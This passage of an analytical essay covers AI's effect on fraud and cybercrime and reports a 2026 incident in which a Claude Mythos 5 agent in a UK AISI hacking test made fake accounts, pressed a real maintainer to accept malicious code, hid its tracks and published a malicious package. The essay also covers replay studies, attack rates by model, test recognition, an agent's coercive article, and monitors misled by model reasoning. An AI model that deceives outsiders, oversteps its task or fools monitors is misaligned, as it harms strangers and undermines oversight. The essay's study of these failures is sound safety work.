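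Changes in reporting also affect the totals. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Phishing of older people can hardly have increased seventeenfold in two years, so most of the rise must come from changes in how victims report the crime or how the FBI classifies it. Losses can also rise because cryptocurrency is easier to buy or the compounds have more workers.

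Comparing fraud across languages might provide better evidence. Before 2022, foreign fraudsters wrote poor Finnish or Icelandic, which gave speakers of those languages some protection. Chatbots have removed much of that protection. If fraud since 2022 has grown faster in small language areas than in English-speaking countries, and nothing else explains the difference, translation by models would be a likely cause. The FBI's figures don't allow this comparison because the complaints it receives come mainly from Americans.

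### How much AI has changed crime

Some criminologists and security researchers doubt that AI has changed much. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) examines how offenders have adopted AI by studying what they tell each other. It uses the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of posts from forums where people discuss hacking, stolen accounts, romance scams and other ways of making money. It searches the posts for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to a model), and looks at how offenders regard these tools, whether they manage to adapt them, and whether the tools help anyone learn criminal skills. The last question matters most for uplift, because none of the phishing experiments measured what a beginner gains.

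*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the dark web fraud forum Dread, divides the discussion into six stages of a fraud. Discussion of AI is concentrated in the early stages, especially the one labelled capability. The late stages, execution and extraction, together had only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. The first mentions of AI in these two stages came 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release, around May 2024 and February 2025. The study concludes that its findings only partly support the common view that generative AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime for everyone.

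Forum posts are a better guide to what offenders find worth discussing than to what they do. A worker in Myanmar who pastes every message into ChatGPT has no reason to post about it on Dread. The study found that posts about AI attract no special attention in the capability stage, where AI is most common, and interprets this as a sign that AI has become routine there. People mention a tool less once everybody uses it, so the lack of posts about AI in the late stages is hard to interpret, though offenders who had found a way to automate the theft itself would surely have drawn some attention.

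The email and complaint data partly support the sceptics, but they don't show that AI has made no difference. Translation alone can let workers in a scam compound write to people in countries they couldn't reach before. The sceptics argue more convincingly against the idea that AI has created new kinds of fraud than against the idea that it has made the old ones cheaper.

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years, mainly by improving existing methods. It expected AI to make attackers better at social engineering and at researching their targets.

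In late 2026 the UK's cyber agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that lets AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in a network. The programs were built for security teams to test their own defences, but criminals combine them with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

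According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses are new, and the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run on many targets. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

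The official picture had been less clear three weeks earlier, when the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements can be true, since attackers can use AI more often without exploiting more of the new flaws. They also show how quickly evidence on this subject goes out of date. The forum studies, the email estimate and the FBI's 2025 figures rest wholly or mostly on data from before September 2026, so they can't rule out a sudden increase since then.

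The autumn rise is strong evidence against the view that AI makes little difference to crime in general, because speed and low cost were enough to produce it without any new method. It is much weaker evidence about fraud. The NCSC described programs that break into computers, and an agent that finds a forgotten password or an unprotected server doesn't have to deceive anyone, so it needs no human model in the sense of the 2019 essay. The sharpest increase in AI-assisted crime so far has therefore been in attacks on computers.

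More break-ins could still lead to more fraud. An attacker who wants to send phishing emails from the address of the target's colleague first has to take over that colleague's account, and AI agents may be making that easier.

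## When a model deceives people without being asked

In the frauds and experiments so far, people decided to deceive someone and used a model to do it. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 deceived people without being asked to. It was working as an agent, which means it carried out a long task by itself using software tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, was measuring how well it could hack. The incident is the strongest evidence against the view that all the harm comes from misuse.

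### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

AISI had given the agent a common security exercise in which it had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute let the agent use the internet to download tools and switched off Anthropic's filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute ran such exercises 122 times with seven models.

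In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long effort. It couldn't find a way into the simulated network, so it searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for software that matched the theme of the exercise. It then submitted a malicious change to a public project. The change could help only if a computer in the simulated network ran that project's software, which the agent assumed without good evidence.

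The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent's reply to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair."

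The agent also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. The Record calls some of these messages phishing emails, so a model has now sent such emails to strangers on its own initiative. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

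None of the attempts worked. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it reports that some actions had a limited effect and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse outcomes.

AISI wrote the instructions and has the full record of each run, so it is almost certain that no person directed the deception. But the institute's choices contributed. It hadn't told the agent to avoid social engineering, and in a number of runs an error in the prompt misled the agent into treating the exercise as unsolvable within the rules. That error can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent targeted outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution.

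### Did it think the maintainer was real?

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" in the reasoning it wrote before acting, as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If it believed this, the incident showed a factual mistake more than a willingness to deceive real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI to test this explanation.

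A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks it works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious change. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with another model simulating the internet so that nothing it did could reach a real person. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added information. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person.

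After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm real people and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it had information that a real person would suffer, but it still continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added an explicit prohibition, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays. The prohibition was only in the agent's notes, and it might have worked better in the user's instructions.

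The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly whether the maintainer was real, and it gave many bad arguments that the maintainer wasn't. In 90% of its answers it cited the project's file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was artificial. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task, though they say this is hard to establish.

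These replays have two weaknesses. First, they begin after the agent has planned the attack, so they measure its willingness to continue rather than to start. Second, the maintainer in a replay is simulated, so a model would be right to suspect this, whatever its notes contain.

A wider test by the same researchers avoids the first weakness. They invented 100 scenarios in which a model has tried and failed to solve a security exercise, and recorded whether the model then attacked an outsider.

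| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
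| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The behaviour clearly occurred in more than one run. But the percentages count attempts to deliver code, which some models made without first trying to influence a human reviewer, so the models may have deceived people less often than they tried to deliver code. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult.

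The low rates for the newest Claude models are hard to interpret. Suspicion that the researchers were testing their conduct appeared far more often in their runs than in those of Mythos 5, where it appeared in only 2%. The newest models may behave better, or they may be better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's rate may not reflect how it would act on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

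### Other agents and other outsiders

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it on.

Mythos 5 caused the most worrying of the four cases. It registered an account with a disposable email address and published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database. This did more damage than anything in the AISI test, apparently without the model having to persuade anyone. Again, almost certainly no person asked for it, since Anthropic has the complete record and has published the transcript.

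Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. AISI's case looks worse in some of these respects. The agent disguised its earlier activity when challenged. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

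In a real incident in February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents, submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. A maintainer rejected the code, and the agent then published a personal attack on him. Anthropic calls the agent autonomous and describes the attack as an attempt to coerce the maintainer into reversing his decision.

The OpenClaw agent's article was pressure rather than deception, and the evidence that nobody directed it is much weaker. AISI and Anthropic wrote the instructions for their own agents and could read every step. The OpenClaw agent had an outside operator, who might have told it to fight back when people rejected its work, or suggested the article. Anthropic describes the case only briefly and doesn't address this. The operator's instructions and the agent's logs could settle the question. Until they do, the case is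 better treated as possibly unprompted coercion, which is closely related to model-initiated deception.

### Whose goal, and whose knowledge of people

We can compare cases like these with fraud by asking who supplied the harmful goal, whether the harm was done using knowledge of people, and whether a system without models of humans would have been unable to do it. The table applies these questions to the phishing experiment in Braunschweig, the scam operation in Poipet that OpenAI disrupted, and the July incident.

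| Case | Who supplied the harmful goal? | Did knowledge of people do the work? | Would a system without human models have been unable to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braunschweig | The researchers, in the role of criminals | Partly | No for the generic emails, yes for the personal ones |
| Poipet | The scammers | In the romantic chats, but much less in the forged documents | Yes for the chats, probably not for the documents |
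| July incident | No person asked for deception; the model chose it | It shaped the attempt, which failed | No for the malicious code, yes for the pressure on the maintainer |

In Braunschweig, roughly half to two-thirds of the clicks on the personal emails would have come without any knowledge of the individual, judging by how often the same kind of people clicked on the generic emails. An ordinary mailing program could have sent the password reset email to everybody, since the knowledge of people it relied on came from the person who wrote the text. Deception always draws on somebody's knowledge of people, and a language model matters most when it replaces knowledge that the attacker lacks or can't afford.

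The same is true of the fraud in Poipet. A system that couldn't model people couldn't have written weeks of affectionate messages. But the fraud didn't require that ability, because people could have written the messages, as scam workers did before chatbots existed.

The July incident is the only one of the three in which the model deceived people without being asked. AISI had switched off the model's filters and told it to attack, which arguably supplied part of a harmful goal. But the target was the institute's own simulated network, which it had permission to attack, and nobody had asked the agent to involve strangers, so the instruction doesn't excuse the deception.

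Knowledge of people also mattered more here than in most phishing. To invent supporters for a code change, the agent had to predict that a maintainer gives way more easily when several people seem to want the same thing. A system that knew only about software could have written the malicious code, but it would have had no reason to expect fake supporters to help. The prediction was wrong in this case, and the PyPI incident, which needed much less knowledge of people, got further.

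The model could have done all of this without a lasting goal of its own. Such a goal would affect what the model did after the task ended, or when the goal conflicted with the task, and neither AISI nor Anthropic reports such behavior. AISI concludes that the agent was trying to solve the exercise. The closest thing to an exception is that one agent left accounts and messages for others, which remained after its run ended. But the agents that used them had the same exercise to solve, so the task explains this too.

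Whether the agent deceives the maintainer for its own ends or for AISI's matters a great deal for prevention, though it makes no difference to him. If deception is a means to an assigned task, solvable tasks, clear prohibitions and a network with no outside access should remove most of it, as the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK" did in 22 of 25 replays. But an agent with goals of its own might obey every prohibition until it could safely ignore one.

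### Replies on behalf of the 2019 argument

The July incident fits part of what Kumar and Garrabrant expected. Anthropic meant to build a model that doesn't deceive strangers, but the model it built sometimes does. *Thoughts on Human Models* counts this kind of failure among bugs, which include cases where builders are confused about what they are doing. However, the agent set out to deceive outsiders rather than its own overseers. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped complete tasks, whether or not it was sound. Anthropic looked for a cause of the biased reasoning in its own incidents and couldn't find a single one.

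Criminals' use of models fits the warning less well, and defenders of the argument have several replies.

They can argue that a system close to manipulation is dangerous whoever steers it. The essay supports the premise that modeling humans makes manipulation easier, but applying the argument to thieves is a later reconstruction. Kumar and Garrabrant come closest to the problem of who controls a system when they remark that giving everyone, or a few people, a superintelligent system without human values might not lead to a good future. But they raise this as a difficulty for systems that don't model people, so it counts against their own proposal.

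The reply also changes the advice. Builders can deal with a faulty system by finding the fault or by not giving the system models of humans. But a flawless model still writes the message when the customer is a scammer, so the useful measures in that case are refusals, account bans and banks that delay suspicious payments.

Another reply is that the systems of 2023 to 2025 were too weak to test a claim about far more capable ones. This reply has the best support in the text, which is about AGI throughout. But if it rules out GPT-4's failure to manipulate its makers as evidence against the argument, it must also rule out GPT-4's success at writing phishing emails as evidence for it.

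The reply was also stronger in 2025 than it is now. Among OpenAI's models, the share of runs with an attack on an outsider rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with the view that danger grows with ability. Among Anthropic's models, it fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost zero for its successors. If better training caused that fall, developers can make a capable model less likely to manipulate people. If the newer models are only recognising tests, their good behaviour reflects what the testers want to see, which supports the 2019 worry about audits.

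Defenders can also point out that victims report misuse and agencies count it, while a model's own deception may go unnoticed. The essay supports the point about deception, since Kumar and Garrabrant say a system could hide its activity more easily if it understood people. The essay doesn't make the point about crime statistics, but it is a good one. If the maintainer had fallen for the fake accounts, he would probably have blamed a human criminal, and agencies would have counted his complaint as ordinary crime.

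The summer's discoveries also involved some luck. AISI's security staff noticed the July incident because the agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, three days after the first unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a January incident, which the company found only in August. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that what the incidents had in common was "that they weren't being monitored".

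Since then, people have searched much harder for such cases. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found its four known incidents again, but no others as serious. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic's search is evidence that such cases are rare in the material it covered, but that material came largely from testing and training, so it is much weaker evidence about the agents that customers run. The reply would be untestable if its defenders treated every unsuccessful search as a sign of better hiding, so they should name a search that would change their minds. A large random sample of customers' agent logs, with a check on what the agents told outsiders, would be a reasonable choice.

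The same knowledge of people that helps a model deceive also helps it detect fraud, as the phishing filters in the Harvard-led study did. A filter without information about what frightens pensioners, for example, could miss a scam that contains no suspicious link. This counts against the 2019 argument and is a good reason not to judge human models only by the harm they do. Kumar and Garrabrant allow that other considerations might justify human models despite the risks, but they don't mention fraud detection, so this point is also a later addition.

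Models used for detection can be misled by the reasoning they review. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents, the live monitors that can block an action caught them reliably. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because they accepted Mythos 5's argument that the internet was simulated. The 2019 essay helps explain this failure with its transit example, in which officials approve a design because it looks good to them.
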